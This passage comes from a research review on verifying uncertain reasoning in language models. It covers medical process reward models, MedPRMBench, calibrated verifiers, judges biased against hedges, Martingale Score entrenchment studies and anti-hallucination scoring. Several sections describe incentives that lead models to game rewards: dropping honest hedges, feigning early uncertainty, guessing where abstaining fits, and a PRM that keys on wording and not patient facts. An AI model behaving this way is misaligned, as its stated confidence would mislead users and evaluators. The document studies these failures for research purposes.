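*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training that matches a model's hedges to its internal confidence. The method measures how well the model's repeated answers support a claim, then inserts the hedge that people associate with that level of support. Such training could make a model's uncertainty easier to understand, but it would not correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

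### Calibration cannot judge one step

Suppose the breathless patient does have an embolism. A doctor who said 22% after the positive D-dimer gets a Brier score of (0.22 − 1)² = 0.61, and one who said 95% gets 0.0025. On this patient alone, the overconfident doctor looks far better. Across all patients with a positive D-dimer, always saying 22% gives an average score of 0.17, and always saying 95% gives 0.71. The scores reliably favour the better estimate only when there are enough patients for luck to even out.

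A good calibration record also doesn't show that a particular step is valid. The doctor who says 15% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, but writing "15%" after this patient's positive D-dimer ignores the result. Checking only the doctor's patients with a positive D-dimer would reveal that the estimates are 7 points below the true rate. Even that gap would only show that the doctor tends to underestimate the probability for this group, not that the estimate for a particular patient is too low. If this patient's X-ray had shown pneumonia, the evidence would have supported about 9%, and 15% would have been too high. To judge the estimate for this patient, a verifier has to read what the doctor knew about them.

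## How well do automated verifiers judge uncertain steps?

Automated verifiers now catch most of the faults that researchers insert into medical reasoning, but this doesn't show that they can judge whether the strength of a claim matches the strength of its evidence. One common way of training them can reward lucky guesses, and their scores tend to be too high on hard problems. Several language models acting as judges have also rejected correct answers for being hedged.

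### Where a PRM's labels come from

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labelled steps. People can label them, as Lightman and colleagues' workers did for mathematics, but this is expensive. Zheng and colleagues, who built the medical benchmark MedPRMBench, describe a cheaper method called Math-Shepherd. A language model continues a solution many times from the same step, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the known answer. If 12 of 16 continuations reach it, the step scores 0.75. A later system, MedS³, adapts this method to medical questions.

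The method makes sense in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In diagnosis, it can score a bad step higher than a good one. Suppose the breathless patient's recorded diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, and a developer samples 16 continuations from each of two steps. After "this is an embolism, so stop testing", nearly all will end with the recorded diagnosis, so the step scores close to 1. After "the chance of an embolism is about 22%, so order a scan", each continuation must invent a scan result. If the invented results are as accurate as real ones, about 83% will show the clot, so the step scores about 0.83.

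Training on many patients could correct this. Among all patients with a positive D-dimer, declaring an embolism gives the right answer for 22%, and scanning gives it for 93%. A PRM that learned these averages would score the scan higher. But the averages depend on which cases the developer collected, and embolisms may be far more common in a set of exam questions or published cases than in an emergency department.

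| Share of training cases with an embolism | Average score for "this is an embolism" | Average score for "order a scan" |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Once more than about 85% of the cases are embolisms, the hasty step gets the higher score.

Sampling can also give good steps low scores. Zheng and colleagues cite a criticism by Yun and colleagues that it undervalues early steps that are logically sound but do not lead to the right answer. For example, the scan misses the clot in about 4 of every 100 patients with a positive D-dimer. For those patients, "order a scan" would get a low score even though it was the right decision.

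Yun and colleagues' system, Med-PRM (2025), has a language model retrieve medical guidelines and judge each step against them. A guideline that recommends imaging after a raised D-dimer supports ordering the scan whether or not the patient turns out to have a clot. The step labels depend on how well the model reads the guidelines and applies them to the patient.

### Fourteen kinds of inserted error

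To build MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues took questions from seven medical collections and kept those that a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, got wrong at least half the time. One collection already had step-by-step reasoning written by experts. For the others, language models wrote the reasoning, and the team kept only chains that reached the right answer. Language models then inserted errors of one or more types into a copy of each chain, and a program compared the two versions to find which steps had changed. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with an original chain and a corrupted one. The corrupted chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are faulty.

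Eighty-six physicians from top-ranked Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. One physician judged each case, and a different one almost always checked the judgment. The checkers corrected 17.1% of the records. The physicians also found errors in 12.2% of the original chains, which were supposed to be correct. The rate was 17.7% for chains written by experts and 5.3% for those written by language models.

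Two physicians independently labelled each of 1,000 cases with expert-written reasoning. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69 after correcting for chance. Doctors agreed far less when Zwaan and colleagues asked them to name cognitive biases. But both physicians in each pair started from the same proposed labels and could accept them unchanged, which probably raised the agreement.

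The team also dropped 1,600 cases, about 11% of the total, because a vote of three language models rejected a physician's correction. Some of those corrections may have been wrong. But the right label is probably debatable in many of these cases, so removing them makes the benchmark less like real diagnosis.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a PRM from the small model Qwen3-8B on 6,870 other questions prepared in the same way. The table shows how often the PRM caught each type of error.

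| Type of error | How a model inserted it | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Changed a number | 97.5% |
| Dismissed alternative | Presented one acceptable option as the only one | 96.8% |
| Distraction | Added misleading information | 95.5% |
| Needless step | Added a test or other step that would change nothing | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | Used the conclusion as its own support | 91.5% |
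| Invented fact | Made up a result or a piece of history | 86.4% |
| Overconfident claim | Contradicted a stated fact in confident words | 86.3% |
| Narrowed differential | Left out possible diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Wrong context | Ignored the patient's circumstances | 81.0% |
| Wrong sequence | Reversed causes or times | 73.6% |
| Inconsistency | Contradicted another step | 71.3% |
| Missing safety check | Removed a check for danger | 68.8% |
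| False medical claim | Replaced a medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | Deleted a step that later ones need | 53.4% |

### Catching errors without rejecting good steps

The benchmark's main score is macro-F1 multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 is the balanced measure that You and colleagues used for ARES. The trained PRM scored 86.6, and GPT-5.4, the best of the 20 language models that received only instructions, scored 75.4. The table gives more detail on some of the scores on the corrupted chains.

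| Verifier | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| PRM trained on the benchmark | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| Accepting every step | 0% | 100% | 38.5 |

QwQ-32B caught the most faulty steps of any verifier in the table, but it rejected so many sound ones that it scored barely higher than a verifier that accepts every step would. GPT-5.4 caught more faulty steps than the trained PRM but scored lower because it rejected more sound steps, about a quarter of them.

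Some of that lead may come from the PRM being trained on thousands of errors made by the same procedure as those in the test, so it could learn what this benchmark counts as a fault. GPT-5.4 had only a prompt and one example. All the models in the comparison are also older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

Without physician review of its training data, the PRM caught 6.6 percentage points fewer faulty steps and raised false alarms in 5.6% of error-free chains instead of 2.1%. Training on mathematics was a poor substitute for medical training. The best mathematical PRM that Zheng and colleagues could test reliably scored 62.7 and caught only 31.7% of faulty steps.

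The PRM scored high on the benchmark but improved answers only slightly. Three small models wrote 64 solutions to each question in two sets of medical exam questions. Giving more weight in a majority vote to solutions that the PRM scored highly improved accuracy by between 0.24 and 1.10 points over an ordinary majority vote. Letting the PRM choose a single solution was less accurate than an ordinary vote in five of six comparisons.

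### Gaps in the reasoning, and in the reading

The PRM caught 96.8% of dismissed alternatives but only 53.4% of missing prerequisites. One likely reason is that a dismissed alternative is visible in the wording. In the benchmark's example, a step calls one way of measuring radiation "the ONLY acceptable method". Nearly any such claim in a medical explanation is suspect, so a verifier can catch it without knowing much about the subject.

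A reasoning step can be invalid because a prerequisite is missing. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a woman who needs a CT scan for a suspected embolism. Her last kidney test was three months ago, and the injected dye can harm the kidneys. The valid chain includes repeating the kidney test and asking about earlier reactions to the dye. The corrupted chain instead states that she has no known allergies and goes straight to the scan. Each sentence is plausible, so detecting the error requires information about what should have come before. A checklist like VeriDx's, which lists the tests a disease calls for, may detect such omissions better than a model that scores the sentences it is given.

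The pattern has exceptions. The PRM caught 84.9% of narrowed differentials, which are also omissions, and only 67.2% of false medical claims, which are stated in the text but take medical knowledge to spot. More training examples of a fault can help the PRM detect it. Including chains with missing safety checks raised detection of that fault by 20 points, compared with training on the same number of chains without any, and the gain for missing prerequisites was 7 points.

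Another experiment suggests that the PRM made little use of the patient's details. Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same collection and left the reasoning unchanged. A verifier that compared the reasoning with the case should have rejected steps about symptoms and results that the new patient did not have. Yet 96.7% of the PRM's verdicts stayed the same. Even on steps with a missing safety check, where the danger depends on the patient, 92.7% did not change.

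The PRM may have inferred some of the original case from the reasoning, which often repeats the main findings. It may also have relied on wording. The team trained a simple program that was given only the words of a single step, without the question or the other steps. It ranked a faulty step above a sound one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A verifier with this weakness cannot reliably check whether a step uses all the known evidence. If the reasoning omits the X-ray that showed pneumonia, the verifier can tell that "about 22%" is out of date only by using the patient's record. Researchers could test any verifier for this weakness by adding one decisive finding to the record and checking whether the verdict changes.

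### Faults of strength that the labels leave out

MedPRMBench has an error type called overconfidence, but it doesn't cover every step that claims too much. In the benchmark's example, a step calls a patient's dangerously high potassium "completely normal", which is false however confidently it is stated. The step "The D-dimer is positive, so this is an embolism" contradicts nothing in the record, but it treats a 22% chance as a certainty. The nearest type for that error is the narrowed differential, since the step ignores pneumonia and heart failure.

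None of the fourteen types covers excessive hedging. The closest is the needless step, which includes ordering tests that would not change the decision. That label would apply to a doctor who repeats a positive scan "to be certain", but not to one who writes "the D-dimer tells us nothing". These labels therefore don't directly train a PRM to penalize understatement.

Even if the benchmark included such faults, its binary labels could not show how serious each one was. One remedy would be to write several versions of the same step, with claims ranging from "unlikely" to "certain", and have physicians rate how far each is from what the evidence supports. Because the versions would differ only in the strength of the claim, a verifier could not succeed by spotting invented facts or suspicious phrases.

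### Can a verifier's score be trusted as a probability?

Developers often treat a PRM's score for a step as a probability. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores are accurate as probabilities. They interpreted the score for an unfinished solution as the chance that a language model continuing from there would reach the right answer. To measure the true chance, they had the model continue many times and counted how often it succeeded.

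The study compared two process reward models (PRMs) on ordinary competition-style problems and on harder ones from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Both PRMs tended to overestimate the chance of success, especially for weaker models and harder problems. In some cases the error was close to 1, meaning that the PRM estimated a probability of success near 1 when the model almost never succeeded.

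Part of the problem is that no single score can be right for every model. A strong model might succeed nine times in ten from a step where a weak one succeeds three times in ten, and the PRM's input doesn't include which model will continue from that step.

Overestimates matter when a developer uses the score to decide how many attempts to pay for. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

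n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

A model that is right half the time needs 5 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one right answer, and a model that is right a tenth of the time needs 29. If the PRM's estimate is 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, the developer will stop after 5 attempts, which have only a 41% chance of including a right answer.

Park and colleagues retrained the last layer of each PRM to predict a range for the chance of success, such as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They report that this calibrated the scores better than simpler corrections did. A developer who wants to be cautious can plan with the low end of the range.

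Calibration of this kind would not correct the flaw in sampled labels, because a score can accurately estimate something other than whether the step is valid. The table shows three possible meanings of a score for the breathless patient, assuming the recorded diagnosis is an embolism.

| What the score is meant to estimate | "This is an embolism, so stop testing." | "The chance is about 22%, so order a scan." |
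|---|---|---|
| Whether continuations will reach the recorded diagnosis | Close to 1 | About 0.83 |
| Whether the patient has an embolism, on the evidence so far | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Whether the step is justified | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |

Only the last row measures the quality of the step. A verifier perfectly calibrated to the first row would still give the hasty step the better score.

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, reported a verifier with better-calibrated scores. They work for FuturixAI, the company that built it. The verifier is a language model of about 26 billion parameters, adapted to answer multiple-choice questions, such as "is the final answer correct?", with a probability for each option. It gives the probabilities directly, without writing an explanation. Because models can favour an option for its position, the team asks each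 question with the options in both orders and averages the results. They then correct the average:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

They chose a and b once, using 1,024 answers already marked right or wrong. If a were 0.5 and b were 0, for example, a probability of 95% would fall to about 81%.

The verifier's scores served as the reward for training a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. On the answers this model produced during training, the verifier's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the usual method, which takes probabilities from how strongly the same underlying model favours each option letter. The verifier's average Brier score was also better, at 0.077 against 0.106.

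The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the real answers raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards produced no significant gain. The verifier scored an F1 of 0.772 at finding the first faulty step in a solution, against 0.722 for a specialised process reward model, though the verifier is almost four times as large.

The verifier's calibration was worse on hard problems. Where the small model mostly failed, the verifier gave the model's answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were right. Park and colleagues found the same tendency in other verifiers, so developers should be especially wary of high scores on hard problems.

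All these results come from mathematics, where a final answer is right or wrong. For diagnosis, developers could try fitting the same correction to steps that physicians have judged. The corrected score would then estimate the chance that a physician would accept the step, which is much closer to the last row of the table. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about a hundred labels were enough for their verifier to reach its best quality.

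### A penalty for sounding unsure

Developers also use general-purpose language models to judge other models' answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark, EMBER, to test how hedges affect these judges. It includes 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in three versions: one plain, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct, so neither kind of phrase should have affected their decisions.

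The table shows the share of 844 correct answers, all written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | With a confident phrase | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer answers when they contained hedges, and GPT-4o switched to rejecting almost one in five of the correct answers. Confident phrases did not help either, and plain statements mostly did best. This puts an honest author who is unsure at a disadvantage, because readers take a plain statement as nearly certain.

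Having to choose between two answers made the effect larger for three of the judges, including Llama-3-70B, and smaller for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. This fell to 22.8% after the team added hedges to GPT-4o's answers without changing their content. In the table above, hedges reduced the share of correct answers that Llama-3-70B accepted by only 3 percentage points. The effect was probably larger here because the two models' answers were often both right or both wrong, so a slight bias against hedges could decide the comparison. When exactly one of the two answers was right, a hedge on the right one reduced Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0%.

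A reward based on such a judge could train a model to stop hedging. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. It accepted 17.9% of the wrong answers when they were plain and 11.4% when they were hedged. A model that is right 60% of the time and earns 1 point for each accepted answer would average 0.63 points per answer by answering plainly and 0.49 by hedging. Since hedging lowers both acceptance rates, plain answers would earn more regardless of how often the model was right. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier research in which a poorly calibrated reward passed its miscalibration on to the model trained with it.

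People were less easily swayed by how confident an answer sounded. Nine people, in three groups, judged 100 of the factual answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they had the reference answers, and they did not make the head-to-head comparisons. People who rate a chatbot's replies without knowing the right answer may rely more on how sure the chatbot sounds.

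All five judges are several generations old. The larger ones were generally less affected by hedges, so current models may also be less affected. A developer should still check before using one as a verifier, by having it grade the same answers with and without hedges and counting how many verdicts change. In EMBER, better instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Hedges that deserve a lower mark

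EMBER added hedges regardless of whether an answer was right or how strong the evidence was. One of its examples expresses doubt that 53 is the first prime after 50, which anyone can confirm with a few divisions. A judge asked only about correctness should accept that answer, but a teacher grading the reasoning could fairly take off a mark for the unwarranted doubt.

A hedge in a diagnosis can be unwarranted too. Here are four sentences that a doctor might write after the breathless patient's positive D-dimer.

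| Sentence | Fair verdict |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but the D-dimer seems to be positive." | Too weak, because the result is in the record |
| "The D-dimer tells us nothing about an embolism." | Too weak, because the chance rose from 15% to 22% |
| "We cannot exclude an embolism." | True but nearly empty |
| "An embolism is possible, at about 22%, so we should scan." | Sound |

A verifier could detect an empty hedge by changing the evidence and checking whether the sentence would still be acceptable. For example, "We cannot exclude an embolism" would have been just as true after a negative D-dimer, when the chance was about 2%. If a sentence fits patients with a 2%, 22% and 85% chance of embolism, it gives almost no information about any of them, whereas "about 22%" fits only the second patient.

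Removing a verifier's bias against hedges would solve only part of the problem. A verifier that ignored hedges would give "this is an embolism" and "this is possibly an embolism" the same score. Always rewarding hedges would encourage authors to write "we cannot exclude an embolism" about every patient. A better design would score the medical content and the strength of the claim separately, so that an author could lose credit for stating a true conclusion too strongly or too weakly.

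## Can changes of belief be checked without knowing the answer?

Researchers can check changes of belief without knowing the answer, but mostly across many cases at once. A rational reasoner can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will move their belief, so a predictable pattern of changes suggests a fault. In a 2025 test based on this idea, language models tended to strengthen whatever view they started with. In a 2026 test, newer models showed the opposite fault when they received new data.

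### Why expected changes cancel out

A rational reasoner's present belief equals the average belief they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the doctor put the breathless patient's probability of embolism at 15% but expected it to average 20% after the D-dimer test, they would already have reason to believe 20%.

The figures from the worked example pass this check. Of 2,000 such patients, 1,305 test positive and 695 test negative.

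| D-dimer result | How often it occurs | Belief afterwards | Change from 15% | Frequency × belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 65.25% | 21.8% | +6.8 points | 14.25% |
| Negative | 34.75% | 2.2% | −12.8 points | 0.75% |
| Total | 100% | | | 15% |

The rise is about half as large as the fall but nearly twice as common, so the two cancel out. The property restricts only the expected direction of the change, so a doctor can still know in advance that a test will change the estimate a lot.

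If one outcome would raise the probability of a hypothesis, the opposite outcome has to lower it. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation of this rule with witch trials, in which a woman's flight was treated as proof of guilt, and so was her staying, because the devil was said to have detained her. A doctor makes the same mistake by counting a positive D-dimer as evidence of an embolism but dismissing every negative one as a laboratory error.

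The forum post *What's BLUF?* objects that sound forecasts do move predictably. If an event is going to happen, the evidence will on average push a forecast of 60% towards 100%. That is true and compatible with the martingale property. After the D-dimer, the average estimate rises from 15% to 20.9% among patients who have an embolism and falls to 14.0% among those who don't. The doctor doesn't know which group the patient belongs to, and the average across both groups is still 15%.

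### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measurement. They record a reasoner's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If the beliefs have the martingale property, it should be zero, apart from chance. A positive slope means high starting beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than low ones. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of an existing view regardless of the evidence.

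With a slope of 0.07, each extra 10 points of starting belief adds 0.7 points to the expected change. If beliefs that start at 50% stay there on average, those that start at 80% will rise to about 82% on average, and those that start at 20% will fall to about 18%. This effect is small, but the published scores for step-by-step reasoning apply to each step. If the same slope held for five steps, a belief that started at 80% would rise to about 92% on average without any new evidence.

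### Entrenchment in six models

He and colleagues tested six models, all now old: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model reasoned step by step about three kinds of question. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Will a given event happen? (from forecasting sites) | 0.037 |
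| Is a contested opinion right? (from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView) | 0.103 |
| Should an AI conference accept this paper, given its abstract and reviews? | 0.086 |

The models worked under three sets of instructions, which made 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. The score was positive in 51 of them, and statistically significant in 48 of those. All three negative scores came from paper review when the models were told to argue only for the existing belief. The published average for paper review seems to leave out the minus signs, since the individual scores average about 0.057 with them included. That is still higher than the average for forecasting.

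Telling models to be open-minded made little difference to their scores. The average was 0.072 when the instructions included "always consider the possibility that you may be wrong", compared with 0.075 with no special instructions and 0.082 with instructions to defend the existing belief. These differences are all smaller than the margins of error, which were 0.014 to 0.018. In forecasting alone, instructions to defend the existing belief raised the scores.

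Debates between two copies of a model had mixed results. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none was statistically significant. In paper review, all 18 were positive, and many were larger than the scores for step-by-step reasoning.

He and colleagues compared the size of each combination's Martingale Score with its Brier score and found that entrenchment went with worse forecasts. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, their fitted line gives a score slightly better than that when the Martingale Score is zero, and worse when it is 0.04. They describe the link as causal, but the models and instructions they compared could differ in ways they did not adjust for, although they adjusted for several. They did not show such a link for paper review, and the opinion questions have no agreed answers to check against.

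### When careful reasoning gets a bad score

A positive score doesn't always indicate a fault, because the martingale property holds in real data only if the starting beliefs match the true frequencies. For example, a doctor who starts too close to 50% with two groups of patients can get a positive score even if they apply Bayes' theorem perfectly to each D-dimer result.

| Starting estimate | True share with an embolism | Average estimate after the test | Change |
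|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 36.2% | −3.8 points |
| 60% | 85% | 64.8% | +4.8 points |

The changes differ by 8.6 points and the starting estimates by 20. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 0.43, several times the averages for the language models. Yet the doctor made no error in updating, and both averages moved towards the truth. If the starting estimates had been too extreme instead, the same updating would have produced a negative score.

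Like this doctor, a language model could give a cautious first answer and then find good reasons for it. In forecasting, the link with worse Brier scores counts against that explanation, since good reasons should have improved the forecasts. The explanation remains possible for the opinion questions, which had the highest average score.

A score of zero doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. A doctor who says "15%" before and after every test ignores all the evidence but still scores zero. A doctor who adds ten points to every estimate can also score zero, because the increase changes only the constant in the equation and leaves the slope at zero.

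Another problem is that the score partly reflects how the reasoning affected GPT-4o, the judge, because the team asked it for its own probability "as an independent third-party observer". Two people each did the same task on about 20 problems, and their probabilities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations show that different readers react similarly to the text, but not that they have recovered the first model's confidence.

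The judge also received the whole chain of reasoning at once, with instructions to rate each step only on what came before it. If the ending influenced its rating of the opening, as knowing how a case turned out influences doctors' judgments, it would have rated the opening higher in chains that went on to rise. That alone could produce a positive slope. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent later steps from influencing earlier ratings.

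### Why one chain is rarely enough

The Martingale Score describes a collection of chains, so it can't identify a faulty step. A model that goes from 60% to 90% may be entrenched or may have noticed something important. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a related test that can occasionally reject a single series of beliefs. They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. If a rational reasoner starts at probability p and eventually learns the truth, the expected movement is

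p × (1 − p)

For a reasoner who starts at 50%, this is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin report that such a reasoner, if rational, has at most a 5% chance of moving more than 2.065. Going from 50% to 90%, then to 10%, back to 90% and back to 10% gives a movement of 0.16 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.08. A verifier could therefore object to a model whose estimates moved this way, even without understanding the subject.

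There is no similar limit on how little a belief can move. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly, so an observer's belief can rationally rise from 50% to 100% with almost no movement in this sense. An entrenched model's belief can follow the same path, so a verifier has to read the reasons given for each change to tell the model from the rational observer.

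### Newer models overreact to new data

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find the best chemical reaction conditions, protein variants and similar combinations. They proposed a batch of experiments, received the results and proposed another batch. A judge model used each model's reasoning to estimate the probability that model gave to each option being part of the best combination.

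The team first had to correct for errors in the judge's readings. If the judge happens to read one belief too high, its next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. This pushes the slope below zero. A simulated agent that updated perfectly got a score of −0.035 when the team added random errors to its beliefs. Their correction uses the reading from one step earlier, whose error is separate:

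corrected score = Cov(change, previous belief) / Cov(starting belief, previous belief)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The correction brought the simulated agent's score to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Random errors of this kind would have hidden entrenchment in the earlier study rather than created it.

After the correction, the models' slopes were still negative, and their beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to new data. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later batches. Poor initial guesses could explain part of that first change, but the slopes were also negative in later rounds.

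The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the study by He and colleagues, models thought further about what they already had, while in the one by Akke and colleagues, they received new results each round. A model could raise its estimate from 22% to 40% by rereading the same D-dimer result, then change it too much after a minor new finding. But the second study also used newer models and a different subject, and either could explain the difference. People overreact too, according to Augenblick and Rabin, who report that more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events moved their beliefs about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified.

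Tests with known answers give mixed results on whether longer reasoning makes a model less attached to its first opinion. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that full step-by-step reasoning often reproduced a model's initial wrong answer. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, although extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 11 models had to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples. Models that more often tried to disprove their own guesses tended to succeed more. Extended thinking also improved success, but those gains did not come from trying to disprove guesses.

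### Changes of belief as a training signal

He et al. suggested that developers could train models to lower their Martingale Scores. Training only for a lower score would reward a model for never changing its beliefs, so the training would also need a measure of accuracy.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a version of the martingale property. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Since its own answers contain no new evidence, its probabilities should not drift. For Llama-3.1-8B, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Training against the drift reduced it substantially without lowering accuracy. This makes a model more consistent, but a consistently wrong model would still pass a test for drift.

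Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured confidence within a single chain of reasoning. They cut the chain off at several points, asked the model for its answer each time, and counted how often it matched the final one. If the answers already matched often at the start, the later reasoning had probably not influenced the final answer. On a set of common-sense questions, such chains averaged 0.47 logical flaws, compared with 0.17 for chains in which confidence grew gradually. The difference remained among correct answers, so the method can detect some poor reasoning that reaches the right answer. The difference was much smaller on three other sets of questions.

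Gradual growth of this kind doesn't violate the martingale property. The researchers measure agreement with the answer the model eventually settles on. This agreement should rise on average, just as the estimated probability of an embolism rises among patients who turn out to have one.

They then rewarded gradual growth during training. On hard arithmetic puzzles, a small model trained this way reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with 19.1% for ordinary training, and the share of its solutions with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. During training, the method compares the early answers with the known correct one, although the paper's summary describes it as needing no external labels.

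The reward also favors rising confidence over steady confidence, which matters for diagnosis. It multiplies confidence at six points in the chain by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and subtracts the sum from the score the solution would otherwise get. A chain that is fully confident in the right answer throughout has a sum of 0, while one whose confidence climbs evenly from 0 to 1 has a sum of −0.7 and so gains a bonus. If a patient's record opened with a decisive scan, a model would get a higher reward by acting unsure at first than by accepting the scan at once.

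*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating what the evidence supports at every step. In one task, an object is under one of four cups and the model has lifted two without finding it. Each remaining cup has a probability of one half, so guessing scores badly even when the guess is right. Before training, models answered in 3% to 68% of the turns in which the evidence was insufficient and their own notes still listed several possibilities. After training, they answered in at most 2.2% of such turns. The method requires a simulator that specifies exactly how each hidden answer would produce each observation, and no such simulator exists for a breathless patient.

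## Which rewards make honest confidence pay?

A reward encourages honest confidence if a model scores highest, on average, by stating its true chance of being right. The usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, doesn't do this, because saying "I don't know" never scores higher than guessing. Subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score fixes this, and small models trained this way have become much better calibrated with little loss of accuracy. But some similar-looking formulas encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose, or to claim certainty every time.

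### Why guessing pays

Suppose a user asks a model for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, and the model gets one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random date scores 1/365 of a point on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

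The same reward does not depend on how strongly a model states its answer. After the breathless patient's positive D-dimer, "there is certainly no embolism" and "there is probably no embolism, at about 78%" get equal scores, whether or not the scan finds an embolism.

Most public tests of language models use this scoring too. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below an answer containing made-up facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

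They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained when it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason not to use the method.

### A penalty for wrong answers

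Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. At 80%, the expected reward is +0.2, and answering is better.

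This is Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold in another setting. If a right answer does 1 unit of good (B) and a wrong one does 3 units of harm (H), the threshold H / (H + B) is 3/4. Some human exams, including older versions of the SAT, have used the same idea.

The proposal also requires each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, a model can't adapt its answers to a test's scoring, and no single way of answering suits every test. With the penalty stated, the same model can guess when it is zero and abstain when it is high. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the questions state the scoring.

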